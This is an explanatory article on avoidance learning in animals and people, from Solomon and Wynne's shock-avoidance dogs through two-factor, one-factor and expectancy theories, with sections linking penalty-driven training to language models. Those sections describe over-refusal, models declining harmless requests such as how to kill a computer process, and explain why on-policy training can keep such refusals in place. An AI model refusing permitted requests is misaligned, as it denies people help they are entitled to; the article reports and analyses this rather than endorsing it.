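# Avoidance learning and why penalty-driven behavior persists in animals, people and trained models

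## What avoidance learning is and the puzzle it poses

Avoidance learning is learning to prevent an unpleasant event before it happens. Much of it is useful, as when people stay out of a damaged building after a major earthquake, an example from *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015). But avoidance can also persist for years when there is no threat. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep away from anything that might carry contamination, and people with social phobia turn down invitations, so they miss experiences that might have corrected the fear. Psychologists studied avoidance intensively in the mid-twentieth century, largely dropped it after the 1970s, and have recently returned to it. A related question about AI systems trained by reward and penalty is whether a chatbot turns down harmless requests for anything like the reason an animal keeps running from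 a danger long past.

In the field's best-known experiment, published in 1953 as *Traumatic Avoidance Learning: Acquisition in Normal Dogs*, Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne trained 30 dogs, one at a time, in a box with two compartments separated by a barrier. Each trial began when the lights went out in the dog's compartment and a gate rose, so the dog could jump the barrier to the other side. Ten seconds later, a strong electric shock came on. The dog could escape the shock by jumping after it started, or avoid it entirely by jumping within the ten seconds.

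The dogs first avoided the shock on about the fifth trial, and half of them had received their last shock by trial 12. Each dog received 7.8 shocks on average. People still cite the experiment because the dogs kept jumping after their last shock, and their jumps got quicker.

Solomon and Wynne, now working with Leon Kamin, tested ways to stop the dogs from jumping in *Traumatic Avoidance Learning: The Outcomes of Several Extinction Procedures with Dogs* (1953). The simplest was to turn off the shock permanently and keep giving the signal. In the original training, the signal was the darkened compartment and the rising gate, though several later accounts, including that of Krypotos and colleagues, describe it as a buzzer. Ronald Melzack's doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain* (1954), reports that the dogs kept jumping through all 200 test trials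 without any change. Solomon and his colleagues also tried blocking the jump with glass and shocking the dogs for jumping.

### Two kinds of conditioning

Two kinds of learning seem to be at work in that box. One is classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov made famous with dogs that salivated at the sound of a metronome because food had regularly followed it. The metronome is the conditioned stimulus (CS), and the food is the unconditioned stimulus (US). By definition, the animal's response in classical conditioning doesn't affect the outcome, so the food comes whether or not the dog salivates. For Solomon and Wynne's dogs, the darkness and the gate were the CS, or warning signal, and the shock was the US, or aversive outcome.

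The other is instrumental conditioning, in which the outcome depends on what the animal does, as when a rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet. Reinforcement is any consequence that makes a behavior more frequent, and punishment is any consequence that makes it less frequent. Reinforcement is positive when the behavior brings something, like the pellet, and negative when the behavior ends or prevents something, like a shock. Negative reinforcement therefore strengthens behavior, although people often use the term to mean punishment.

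Early researchers thought avoidance was purely classical conditioning. In Vladimir Bekhterev's laboratory, a dog heard or saw a signal and then received a shock, and after some repetitions it lifted its leg at the signal, before any shock arrived. This looks much like Pavlov's dogs salivating at a signal for food, but Krypotos and colleagues point out two differences. Salivating is an automatic response to food, whereas the experimenter chose the leg movement, which a dog can make at will. More important, lifting the leg prevented the shock, whereas salivating had no effect on whether Pavlov's dogs got food. When the animal's action determines whether the outcome occurs, the procedure is at least partly instrumental, which raises the question of what reinforces the action.

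### Escape, active avoidance, passive avoidance

The dog's early jumps in the two-compartment box were escape, because they got it away from a shock that had already started. Its later jumps were avoidance, because they came before the shock and prevented it. Some evidence suggests that escape and avoidance differ in more than timing. Krypotos and colleagues report that common anti-anxiety drugs such as diazepam weaken rats' passive avoidance but leave their escape intact, while drugs that tend to bring on panic attacks make escape easier.

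*Punishment* (Solomon, 1964) uses two thought experiments with rats to show how active and passive avoidance differ. Both take place in a six-foot alley with a start box at one end, a goal box at the other and a floor that can carry current. In the first, the experimenter lifts the gate of the start box, waits five seconds and then electrifies everything except the goal box. The rat soon learns to run to the goal box before the shock, which is active avoidance. In the second, a hungry rat has already learned to run down the alley for food. The experimenter takes the food away and shocks the rat in the alley and the goal box, and the rat stops running and stays in the start box. This is punishment, and the rat has learned passive avoidance, which means holding back a response because something bad has followed it.

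Solomon noticed that active avoidance training and punishment differ in what the experimenter specifies. In active avoidance training, the experimenter specifies what the rat must do to avoid the shock, and what the rat was doing beforehand hardly matters. In punishment, the experimenter specifies which act brings the shock, and the rat can avoid it by doing anything else. In both procedures, a rat that has learned what to do or not do gets no shocks.

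Extinction means both the procedure of ending the reward or aversive outcome and the decline in behavior that normally follows. A rat whose lever stops delivering pellets will press for a while, often harder than before, and then stop. Pavlov's dogs stopped salivating to the metronome after hearing it enough times without getting food. Solomon, Kamin and Wynne's dogs went through the extinction procedure, but their avoidance behavior did not decline.

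### How can nothing be a reward?

A rat rewarded with a pellet can see and eat it, but a dog that jumps in time to avoid a shock gets only ten seconds in which nothing much happens. Most people would say that the dog jumps because jumping prevents the shock. Krypotos and colleagues explain that psychologists of the time could not give this answer because it made a shock that had not occurred the cause of the jump, while behaviorism, which then dominated the field, required explanations based only on observable events.

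It was reasonable to doubt that a missing shock could reinforce behavior. Shocks are absent nearly all the time, including while a dog eats and sleeps, and nobody supposes that their absence reinforces eating or sleeping. If a missing shock reinforces jumping but not sleeping, that must be because a shock was due when the dog jumped. The hard part is explaining what it means for a shock to be due without appealing to the dog's expectations. The American psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer proposed in 1947 that the reinforcer is a real event, the drop in fear when the warning signal ends.

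A missing shock also does not always reward whatever came before it, and Solomon's 1964 article reviews experiments in which it did the reverse. In 1934, Harold Schlosberg trained rats to avoid shock by flexing a paw, and every successful flexion seemed to weaken the habit. The rats would avoid a few shocks, lapse, receive some more, and start flexing again, and they never got above 30 percent success. In Walter Hunter's 1935 experiment, rats avoided shock by running around a circular maze, and each success made the next more likely. The missing shock was roughly the same in both experiments, but it strengthened running and weakened flexing.

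Dogs also learn some avoidance responses much faster than others. In a 1949 experiment by W. J. Brogden, 30 dogs that had to lift a forepaw took between 200 and 600 trials to reach 20 avoidances in a row. In the two-compartment box, many dogs began their run of perfect trials after 5 to 15. College students quickly learned to avoid a shock by moving a knob along a slot, but many failed to learn at all when the required response was a toe twitch.

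Solomon thought that fast, reflexive movements make poor avoidance responses. A shock to the paw makes a dog flex it within about a third of a second, too fast for the dog to choose, whereas jumping a barrier takes longer and the dog has to get it right. He also noted that the responses animals learn fastest as avoidance are the ones they are slowest to give up. Solomon and Wynne's famous dogs may therefore have been more persistent than is typical of avoidance, because the experiment used a strong shock and a response that dogs learn almost at once, which are close to the best conditions for producing a lasting habit. By contrast, anyone who had studied only paw flexion would have thought avoidance was weak.

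### Why doesn't it stop?

Melzack pointed out that the proverb "a burnt child dreads the fire" was awkward for the psychology of the 1950s. On the usual view, repeated experience strengthens a response, and the response fades when the experience stops. A child should therefore need a fresh burn every so often to stay afraid of the stove. Children don't need one, and the dogs didn't need fresh shocks to keep avoiding them. Schlosberg's rats did behave as the usual view predicts, cycling between success and relapse.

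Part of the answer comes from comparing what the learner experiences in training with what it experiences after the experimenter stops delivering the food or the shock.

| Procedure | In training | After the experimenter ends the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning with food | Metronome, food | Metronome, no food |
| Pressing a lever for food | Press, food | Press, no food |
| Escape | Shock, run, relief | No shock to run from |
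| Active avoidance, once the animal has learned it | Signal, jump, no shock | Signal, jump, no shock |
| Passive avoidance, once the animal has learned it | Stay put, no shock | Stay put, no shock |

In the first three rows, the animal can find out on the first trial that conditions have changed, but in the last two it can't find out as long as it keeps doing what it has learned.

This is why Solomon and Wynne doubted that one can separate acquisition from extinction in their experiment. Take a dog that received its last shock on trial 12. On trial 13 the lights go out, the gate rises, the dog jumps and nothing happens. The trial would be identical for the dog if the experimenter had disconnected the shock the night before. We could call the first case training and the second extinction, but the dog cannot detect the difference. It seems just as fair to say that each dog's extinction began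 right after its last shock. In that case the dogs were getting faster during extinction, which is supposed to weaken a response. Jumping faster also made a dog less likely to discover that the shock was gone, because it could learn this only by still being in the dark compartment at the ten-second mark.

The dog looks foolish to an observer, but its behavior is hard to fault given what it has experienced. Jumping takes little effort, the shock was severe, and nothing the dog has experienced since trial 12 counts against the view that jumping keeps it safe.

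*Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning*, a 2019 review of work on anxious temperaments and post-traumatic stress, covers the Wistar-Kyoto rat, a strain that learns avoidance almost perfectly. Like the dogs, a rat that always avoids cannot notice that the experimenter has switched from training to extinction, because it is never there when the shock fails to come. But in one set of experiments the rats did avoid less by the end of an extinction session, which means they had sat through signals with no shock. On the first trial of the next session they avoided again. Housing the rats in pairs, which was meant to make them less anxious, sped up the decline within a session but made no difference to that first trial. Not seeing that the shocks had stopped therefore cannot fully explain why these rats kept avoiding.

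### Reinforcement learning in machines

Computer scientists borrowed the word "reinforcement" for a family of methods in which a program, called an agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a number the designer has assigned to the result. A penalty is a negative reward, or a lower one. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance of going left in a given state. The value of a state is the agent's estimate of how much reward it will collect from there on.

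Learning runs on the gap between what the agent predicted and what it got, the prediction error. In the most common form of the arithmetic,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the state the agent was in, r is the reward it has just received, V(s′) is the value of the state where it has ended up, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. Say a warehouse robot stands at a junction that it values at 2. It goes left, earns 1 point, and arrives at a spot that it values at 5. With γ at 0.9 the error is 1 + 4.5 − 2, or 3.5. Things went better than predicted. The agent then moves its old estimate a fraction of the way toward the new one; with a fraction of one tenth, the junction is now worth 2.35. Many methods use the same error to adjust the policy. A positive error makes the action just taken more likely the next time, and a negative error makes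 it less likely. When the error reaches zero, neither the value nor the policy moves.

Training is on-policy when the agent learns only from actions it has just sampled from its current policy. Off-policy methods can also learn from old records or another agent's behavior. This difference determines what an agent can find out. If the robot's policy gives the left-hand passage one chance in a million, the robot will almost never go there, and on-policy training will give it almost no information about what the passage contains. The odds of going left can still shift a little by accident, because a neural network uses the same weights for many states and actions, and changing them for one changes others.

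### How language models come to refuse

A language model is first trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next fragment. At this stage it will continue almost any text, including a recipe for a poison. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on example conversations, written by people or other models, so that it learns to answer in the same way. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the request is the state, the model's answer is the action, and a grader supplies the reward. The grader may be a second model that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer, a model that checks answers against written rules, or, for mathematics and code, a program that tests whether the answer works. Usually the model writes several answers to a request, the grader scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the training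 is on-policy or close to it.

Models learn to refuse at both stages of training. In some of the example conversations, the assistant declines a harmful request, such as one for help making a nerve agent. In the reinforcement stage, complying with such a request gets a low score and refusing gets a high one. The low score is only a number that the training program uses to adjust the network, and the method doesn't depend on the model feeling anything. Developers also want the model to be useful, so the same training rewards full answers to ordinary questions. Both pressures affect how models respond to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Models sometimes refuse those too, which is usually called over-refusal.

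In their original training, the dogs received no penalty for a needless jump, whereas a grader can mark down a model's needless refusal. But the model's position still resembles the dog's when every answer it samples is a refusal, because the grader scores only sampled answers. The refusals get low scores, and the helpful answer is never scored.

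## First explanation: fear reduction rewards the response

In *On the dual nature of learning*, Mowrer (1947) argued that an animal in an avoidance experiment learns in two ways. Classical conditioning teaches it to fear the warning signal, because the signal repeatedly comes just before the shock. Instrumental conditioning then teaches it to do whatever reduces that fear. Psychologists call this two-factor theory.

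Clark Hull, a leading learning theorist of the 1940s, held that rewards work by lowering a drive, as food lowers hunger, so Mowrer could treat fear as another drive. The American psychologist Neal Miller went further and attributed all reinforcement in escape and avoidance to fear reduction. Mowrer thought that pairing the signal with the shock was enough to create the fear, and Krypotos and colleagues judge that Mowrer's version fitted the experiments better.

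### One trial, step by step

A dog in Solomon and Wynne's box has already had half a dozen shocks. Darkness came before several of them, so it now frightens the dog. The lights go out and the gate rises. Four seconds later the dog jumps the barrier into a lit compartment, away from the darkness, and its fear falls. Because the fall in fear comes right after the jump, it makes the dog more likely to jump the next time the lights go out. No shock comes at ten seconds, but the fall in fear has already rewarded the jump.

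On this account, the dog is escaping from a signal it has learned to fear rather than avoiding a shock. Mowrer regarded the missing shock as a by-product. The account also explains why a missing shock does not reinforce sleeping, since a sleeping dog has no fear to reduce.

Miller's 1948 experiment supports this explanation. He shocked rats in a white compartment until they learned to run through an open door into a black one. Then he turned off the shock, closed the door and fitted a small wheel that opened it. About half of the rats learned to turn the wheel, and got faster at it. When he changed the apparatus so that only a bar would open the door, they stopped turning the wheel and learned to press the bar. The rats learned both responses without further shocks, so something other than the end of pain was rewarding them, probably getting away from the white compartment.

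A successful avoidance response usually ends the signal and cancels the shock. In a 1956 experiment, Kamin, who had worked on the dog experiments, tested these two effects separately in rats. Running did both for one group, only ended the signal for a second, only cancelled the shock for a third, and did neither for a control group. The rats whose running did both learned best, and the controls learned least. Rats whose running only ended the signal still learned something, as Mowrer would have expected. But rats whose running only cancelled the shock learned about as well, which Mowrer's theory did not obviously explain.

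In 1962, Solomon and Lucille Turner tested the claim that fear and response are learned separately. They taught dogs to press a panel to avoid shock when a light dimmed. Then they paralyzed the dogs with the drug curare and played two tones, one followed by shock and the other not. After the drug wore off, the dogs pressed the panel when they heard the tone that had come before shock and mostly ignored the other. The dogs could not have practiced pressing in response to either tone while paralyzed, so fear learned in one setting must have set off a response learned in another.

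In exposure therapy, patients repeatedly face what they fear. According to the theory, if patients leave while still frightened, the relief should reward leaving, so therapists kept them in the situation until the fear had come down. Krypotos and colleagues report, however, that patients improve about as much when they stop with their fear still high. Ending an agreed session is not quite the same as fleeing, but relief should work the same way in both cases, so this finding counts against the simplest form of the theory.

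### Why avoidance should fade

Two-factor theory explains well how avoidance starts but has trouble explaining why it continues. Each time the dog jumps soon enough to avoid the shock, it experiences the signal without the shock. This is classical extinction, so every successful trial should make the dog a little less afraid, giving it less reason to jump and less relief when it does.

Suppose each harmless trial removes a tenth of the remaining fear. After 20 trials the dog would have about 12 percent of its fear left, and after 200 practically none. Fear might well fade more slowly, but the dog should still jump later and later and eventually stop, until perhaps another shock starts it jumping again. Schlosberg's rats went through cycles like that, but Solomon and Wynne's dogs did not.

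### Solomon and Wynne's repair

Solomon and Wynne tried to save the theory with two additions in *Traumatic Avoidance Learning: The Principles of Anxiety Conservation and Partial Irreversibility* (1954). Under the principle of anxiety conservation, the bodily reaction of fear takes time to build, and a well-practiced dog jumps the barrier within a few seconds, before it has become very afraid. This would explain why experienced dogs look calm. The dog also never experiences the later part of the signal without a shock following it. If it always jumps at two seconds, the darkness between the third second and the tenth stays as frightening as it was on the day of the last shock.

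The principle also explains how the habit could renew itself. The first two seconds of darkness pass without shock on every trial, so they should slowly become less frightening. The dog then waits four or five seconds before jumping, long enough to reach a part of the darkness that still frightens it badly. Jumping now brings a large relief, so the next few jumps should be quick again.

Conservation can slow extinction but not prevent it. Each slow jump exposes the dog to a little more harmless darkness, so eventually the whole ten seconds should stop frightening it. Solomon and Wynne introduced partial irreversibility to fill this gap. They had used a shock just below the strength that locks an animal's muscles, and they proposed that conditioning with such intense pain permanently changes an animal, so that its fear can weaken but never disappear.

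The second principle, irreversibility, is the weaker of the two. Experimenters can test conservation by exposing an animal to the signal for longer than it would choose to stay. Irreversibility is much harder to test, because a theorist can use it after the fact to explain any habit that persists, and Solomon and Wynne had no separate way to tell when a shock was strong enough to have this effect.

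To study the bodily side of fear, researchers in a small 1955 experiment cut the nerves that produce much of a dog's racing heart and other signs of alarm. Dogs that had the operation before training learned more slowly, and some later stopped jumping on their own. Dogs that had it after training kept jumping. The bodily reaction therefore seems to help establish avoidance but matter much less for maintaining it, which is awkward for a theory that requires fear at every jump.

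### Signals in series

The American psychologist Donald Levis thought that fear would be conserved much better if the warning came in distinct stages. In his experiments, a rat might hear a tone for a few seconds, then see a flashing light, then hear a buzzer, and then receive a shock. A trained rat runs when it hears the tone, so it is not exposed to the light or the buzzer and stays afraid of both.

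After the shock is turned off, the rat's fear of the tone fades and it runs later and later, until it is still there when the light comes on. The light still frightens it, and because the light followed the tone, the rat becomes afraid of the tone again and goes back to running early, even though it has not been shocked for a long time. After enough of these episodes, its fear of the light fades too, and it stays long enough to hear the buzzer, which can restore fear of both the light and the tone. Fear of the later signals lasts longer because the rat usually runs before they occur.

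Levis's version, unlike Solomon and Wynne's, predicts that rats will keep avoiding for longer if they learn with a series of different signals than if they learn with one unchanging signal of the same total length. This is because a rat can generalize easily from the first seconds of a tone to the last but not from a tone to a buzzer. Levis and his colleagues found this difference in several experiments. He and the psychologist Thomas Stampfl thought that human fears have the same structure. Someone who checks the stove as soon as they feel uneasy never goes on to picture the house on fire, so that image stays frightening.

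A series of signals greatly delays extinction but does not prevent it. The mechanism applies only when the response cuts the signal short, so avoidance without any signal is harder to explain with this theory.

### Avoidance without a warning signal

In 1953 the American psychologist Murray Sidman showed that rats can learn to avoid shocks that come without a warning signal. In a typical version of his procedure, a rat that does nothing gets a brief shock every five seconds. Pressing a lever postpones the next shock for twenty seconds, so a rat that always presses again within that time gets no more shocks. Many rats learn to press often enough to avoid most of the shocks. Mowrer's theory requires a signal that the rat can learn to fear and then escape, but Sidman's procedure seems to have none.

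Defenders of the theory, including William Schoenfeld and James Dinsmoor, answered that the warning signals can come from inside the rat. A shock has never come one second after a press, but at nineteen seconds one is close. If the rat can sense how long ago it pressed, from bodily feelings or some internal clock, then the sensation of "a long time since the last press" can become frightening like any other signal. A press replaces it with the sensation of "just pressed," and fear falls. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, written for students of a learning textbook, treats time cues as a standard answer to this objection. The explanation implies that rats should press mostly toward the end of the safe interval. Some do, especially after long training, but others press at a fairly steady rate throughout.

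In *Negative Reinforcement as Shock-Frequency Reduction*, Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline (1966) also set out to remove time as a cue. Shocks came at random moments. A press switched the rat to a program that delivered random shocks less often, until the next shock switched it back. A shock could follow a press immediately, and no particular time since the last press was safe. Rats learned to press anyway, and how much they pressed tracked how much pressing reduced the shock rate. Herrnstein concluded that a lower rate of shock is itself the reinforcer. In his one-factor theory of 1969, fear has no role, and a warning signal only marks when responding will reduce shock.

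This theory easily explains why the dogs kept jumping, since disconnecting the current does not change the rate of shock for a dog that always jumps. Herrnstein and Hineline also found that extinction could be extremely slow in their own procedure. After pressing stopped affecting the shocks, rats pressed as many as 20,000 more times before they quit. Because the shocks had been random from the start, a rat would need many of them to learn that pressing had become useless.

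Later experiments gave Herrnstein's theory mixed support. Lambert and colleagues (1973) gave rats a shock immediately after each press but cancelled five later ones. The rats still pressed, which is hard to explain if the reward is instant relief. But Gardner and Lewis (1976), in *Negative Reinforcement with Shock-Frequency Increase*, found that rats would also press when pressing delayed the next shock by only a few seconds and raised the total number of shocks. Rats evidently care about when shocks come as well as how many there are. Herrnstein's theory can account for this by giving near shocks more weight than distant ones, but it then depends on more than the shock rate.

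### Responses that animals already have

Robert Bolles challenged two-factor theory on different grounds. In *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1970), he doubted that wild animals learn to avoid danger by trial and error at all, because a mouse that needed a dozen encounters with an owl to learn would be killed first. He proposed that a frightened animal falls back on a small set of inborn defenses, mainly freezing, fleeing and fighting. If the experimenter requires one of these responses, the animal learns to avoid almost at once. A rat learns within a handful of trials to run out of a box where it has been shocked. It needs a few dozen to learn to run back and forth between two compartments, because it must return to a place it has just fled. It may need hundreds to learn to press a lever, or may never learn.

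That would also explain why Solomon and Wynne's dogs learned so fast, since jumping out of a dangerous place is close to fleeing. Bolles and his colleagues found that when a rat's response was a natural form of flight, it made little difference whether the response ended the signal. When the response was less natural, ending the signal helped. If ending the signal were the reward, as Mowrer thought, it should have helped in both cases.

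People also show some sign of avoidance without any reward. Krypotos and colleagues describe one of their experiments, in which volunteers saw pictures of two shapes, one always followed by a shock. The experimenters then removed the electrodes, so the volunteers knew no shock could come, and timed them as they made symbolic movements toward or away from the shapes. They were quicker to move away from the shape that had come with shocks than toward it. Their responses had no effect on the pictures, so no relief could have reinforced them. But the measure was a small difference in speed, which is very different from physically moving away to avoid something.

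People can learn to fear dogs from a parent's warnings or by watching someone else panic, and many patients cannot recall any frightening event that began their avoidance. In an experiment by Augustson and Dougher, volunteers learned to treat several arbitrary symbols as belonging together and then received shocks with one of them. When they could press a button to prevent the shock, they pressed it for the other symbols in the group too, though none of those had ever come with a shock. Mowrer's first factor has to widen to include all these routes to fear, but the rest of the theory can stand, because once the fear exists, relief from it can still reward avoidance.

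### Safety signals

Two-factor theory still has to explain Bolles's findings and Kamin's rats that cancelled the shock without ending the signal. Its best explanation is that fear can fall because something reassuring begins, as well as because something frightening stops.

In 1965, Robert Rescorla and Vincent LoLordo showed that a stimulus can acquire this calming effect. They trained dogs to jump back and forth over a barrier to postpone unsignaled shocks, as in Sidman's procedure. In separate sessions, with the dogs confined to one side, they played one tone before shock and another during a period without shock. When they later played the tones while the dogs were jumping, the first made them jump more often and the second less often, although neither tone had been linked to jumping before. Weisman and Litner (1969) used a tone like the second one as a reward. Rats turning a wheel to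 postpone shock turned it faster when fast turning produced the tone, and slower when slow turning did.

A stimulus of this kind is a safety signal, and any avoidance response can produce one. When a rat presses a lever, it feels the lever give and its own muscles move, and on an avoidance schedule few or no shocks follow for a while. Dinsmoor argued in 2001 that such feelings always accompany a response that prevents shock and become rewarding because they precede this safer period. The feeling of having responded can then reduce fear even if the warning signal stays on. Even with Herrnstein and Hineline's random shocks, the moments after a press were on average safer than other moments, so the feeling of pressing could become a safety signal. The same reasoning explains why adding a click or light after a response helps most when the response is unnatural, such as a lever press, and gives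 the animal little other sign that it is safe.

Nobody can observe a rat's sense of having pressed a lever, so a defender of two-factor theory can always suppose that a suitable signal was there. William Baum, a behavior analyst who favors explanations like Herrnstein's, concludes that no experiment can settle the dispute. In his view, one side looks at single responses and the events right next to them, the other looks at how behavior and its consequences relate over long stretches of time, and the choice between them comes down to plausibility and elegance. That seems too pessimistic. Experiments have shown that animals can learn avoidance without ending a warning signal and without reducing the number of shocks, both of which were once serious candidates for what makes avoidance work. But they have not ruled out every hidden safety signal.

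The theory's definition of fear has also had to change, because animals often avoid reliably without looking afraid. The modern reply, published by Oxford University Press, is that fear is best defined as a central state or an expectancy, and that trembling and a fast heartbeat are only some of its possible effects. By this definition, a dog that looks calm can still be afraid. But if fear is the expectation of a shock, then a fall in fear is a change in what the dog expects, and it is simpler to say that the dog jumps because it expects a shock if it stays and none if it jumps.

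## Second explanation: the learner never tests its expectation of harm

In *A cognitive theory of avoidance learning* (1973), the psychologists Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed that after the warning signal, a trained animal expects a shock if it does not respond and no shock if it does. It prefers no shock, so it responds.

Each time the dog jumps soon enough, it confirms its expectation about jumping but leaves its expectation about staying untested. The theory also implies a remedy, which is to block the jump so that the dog finds out what happens when it stays.

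Seligman and Johnston accepted Mowrer's argument that the signal comes to frighten the animal through classical conditioning, but in their theory a practiced response no longer depends on that fear. The dog's fear can fade over many harmless trials while its expectation of what will happen if it stays remains what it was after the last shock, so it keeps jumping even when calm. The theory also explains why a missing shock doesn't reinforce sleeping, since a dog that lies down to sleep expects no shock.

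Behaviorists had refused to explain behavior by expectations, but by 1973 research on classical conditioning had made this position harder to hold. Kamin found in the late 1960s that an animal that already knows a tone predicts shock learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, even if the light and shock occur together many times. This effect, called blocking, occurs because the animal already expects the shock. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this idea in a formula in which an animal learns only to the extent that the outcome differs from its prediction.

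Researchers can ask people what they expect. In *Examining the effect of stress on the flexible updating of avoidance responses*, 61 volunteers learned that one signal came before an unpleasant sound, and then that they could prevent the sound by responding. After this training, they rated how strongly they would expect the sound if they did not respond. The two groups averaged 77 and 80 out of 100, down from 90 and 86 before they had a response available. They also rated the response about 91 percent effective. So the volunteers expected the sound if they did not respond and expected a response to prevent it, and successful avoidance had only slightly weakened the first expectation.

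### Lovibond's expectancy model

Seligman and Johnston did not explain how the animal's fear relates to its expectations. This matters because when Solomon, Kamin and Wynne prevented their dogs from jumping, the dogs' fear came back. If the fear had faded through extinction, blocking the jump should not have revived it.

The psychologist Peter Lovibond closed this gap in 2006 with his expectancy model. He kept the two expectations and added that fear comes from expecting harm. A dog that is free to jump expects no shock and is calm. If the experimenter blocks the jump, the dog expects a shock and is afraid again, even if it has not been shocked for hundreds of trials.

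Lovibond also argued that all such learning, including classical conditioning, consists of propositions, statements that can be true or false, such as "a shock follows the darkness unless I jump." A learner can acquire a proposition by being told it, so the model also covers fears that began with a warning. Lovibond agreed that animals avoid less when a safety signal is present, but he thought this was because they expect no harm then. He rejected the idea that the signal rewards the response.

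Lovibond and his colleagues tested the model on people in *Evidence for expectancy as a mediator of avoidance and anxiety* (2008). Volunteers saw a five-second signal and could avoid a shock by pressing the right button among several. During the ten seconds before the shock was due, they reported how strongly they expected it, while the experimenters measured their sweating, a sign of arousal. Expectation of shock fell once the volunteers had found the right button and returned when the button was unavailable. Having to perform also made the volunteers nervous, so their sweating followed the same pattern only after the experimenters made them press something on every trial. The volunteers also applied what they had learned to another signal for shock.

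If a response and a safety signal both work by changing what the learner expects, each should also be able to block learning about the other, as Kamin's tone blocked learning about the light. *Competition between an avoidance response and a safety signal* reports this effect in two experiments. Volunteers who already knew that a signal meant no shock learned less about a response that also cancelled the shock, and those who already knew about the response learned less about the signal. This is a problem for Mowrer's division of avoidance into two kinds of learning, since separate processes should not compete in this way.

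Fear should also rise when people choose to protect themselves less. *A dimensional measure of safety behavior* describes this pattern in earlier experiments. Volunteers became less afraid when they could easily avoid a shock, but when avoiding it meant giving up a reward, they avoided less and became more afraid.

### The response as an exception

The psychologist Jan De Houwer and his colleagues proposed a more exact account of what the response does. They compared the response to a negative occasion setter, which in classical conditioning is a stimulus that marks an exception to a rule. For example, a tone might come before a shock except when a light is on, so the light marks when the tone is harmless.

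For someone who hates getting wet, a clear sky is like a safety signal, while an umbrella is more like an occasion setter because it has no bearing on whether it rains and only changes whether the rain gets them wet.

De Houwer and colleagues tested the idea in 2005, in an experiment that Krypotos and colleagues describe in detail. First, volunteers saw three signals. A and B always came before a shock, and C did so half the time. Next, they could cancel the shock after A by pressing key X, and the shock after B by pressing key Y. The third phase continued these trials and added others in which pressing X brought a shock. Finally, with no shocks given, the volunteers saw every combination of signal and key and rated how strongly they expected a shock.

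The ratings matched three known properties of occasion setters. Volunteers expected a shock more after A or B alone than when they could also press the correct key. Pairing X with shock did not spoil its effect on A, although it should have if X were simply a sign of safety. Volunteers also expected some protection from using X with B or Y with A, which they had never tried, and they expected less from using either key with C, a signal for which they had never had a key.

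Selective transfer was the most distinctive of these results, because rival theories could not easily explain it, but it is also the weakest. A shock had always followed A and B but had followed C only half the time, so volunteers expected a shock less after C from the start. Suppose they rate the chance of shock at 90% after A and 50% after C, and believe that any key halves it. The key then lowers the rating by 45 points for A and only 25 for C, so it looks more effective with A even though it halves both ratings. In 2011 De Houwer and Mieke Declercq, who had helped develop the occasion-setter account, published evidence against that account on these grounds.

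The more general idea, that people learn when a response works, has held up better. Declercq and De Houwer (2009), in *Evidence for a Hierarchical Structure Underlying Avoidance Behavior*, gave volunteers a single response whose effect depended on which warning signal came before it. The volunteers learned this and used it to avoid bad outcomes. Both the occasion-setter account and a modified version of Lovibond's model can explain the result.

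### Why a protected trial carries no evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes precise the claim that avoidance leaves an expectation untested. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) derives the part of the argument about unprotected trials, and the rest follows from the same formula.

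Suppose the learner thinks the situation is either safe, so that no shock will ever come, or dangerous. Let b be its belief that the situation is safe, as a probability between 0 and 1, and let q be the chance of getting no shock on a trial if the situation is dangerous. When a trial passes without a shock, Bayes' rule gives

new b = b / (b + q(1 − b))

The numerator is the probability that the situation is safe, because a safe situation never produces a shock. The denominator is the total probability of a trial without shock, whether the situation is safe or dangerous.

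On an unprotected trial, the learner does not respond, so q and the denominator are both less than 1, and b rises. If the learner makes a response that always works, it will get no shock even if the danger is real, so q equals 1. The denominator becomes b + 1 − b = 1, and b does not change. The absence of a shock was equally likely whether or not the danger was real, so it is not evidence for either possibility.

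Now suppose the learner starts almost sure of danger, with b at 0.01. If the danger is real, an unprotected trial brings a shock nine times in ten, so q is 0.1. After one unprotected trial without shock, belief in safety is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99), or about 0.09. After two it is 0.50, and after three 0.91. The table also covers a danger that brings a shock only half the time.

| Trials without shock | Belief in safety, protected | Belief in safety, unprotected, danger shocks 9 times in 10 | Belief in safety, unprotected, danger shocks half the time |
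|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.01 | above 0.99 | 0.91 |

The protected learner would still be at 0.01 after a thousand trials. An ideal statistician who had seen only those trials would believe the same thing, so the learner has made no error in reasoning. Learners that keep a running average of results also tend to underrate whatever went badly the first few times.

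The result depends on the learner believing that its response never fails. Suppose it thinks the response works only 91 percent of the time, about what the volunteers estimated for theirs. If the danger is real, about one protected trial in eleven should then bring harm, so each harmless trial is weak evidence of safety. About fifty of them would raise b from 0.01 to one half. But the learner could also conclude from those fifty trials that its response is more reliable than it had thought, and its belief in danger could then survive.

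### Lapses and near misses

Every learner eventually fails to make the avoidance response. In the example above, three such lapses would be enough to change the learner's mind, and Moutoussis and colleagues argue that occasional lapses should slowly end avoidance. They also point out that people with psychiatric disorders don't seem to recover this way.

Some lapses in avoidance don't test the expectation of harm. A dog that jumps at nine seconds instead of two has still jumped before the shock, so under the expectancy theory it learns nothing about what would happen if it stayed. Under two-factor theory, the extra seconds of darkness help extinguish its fear.

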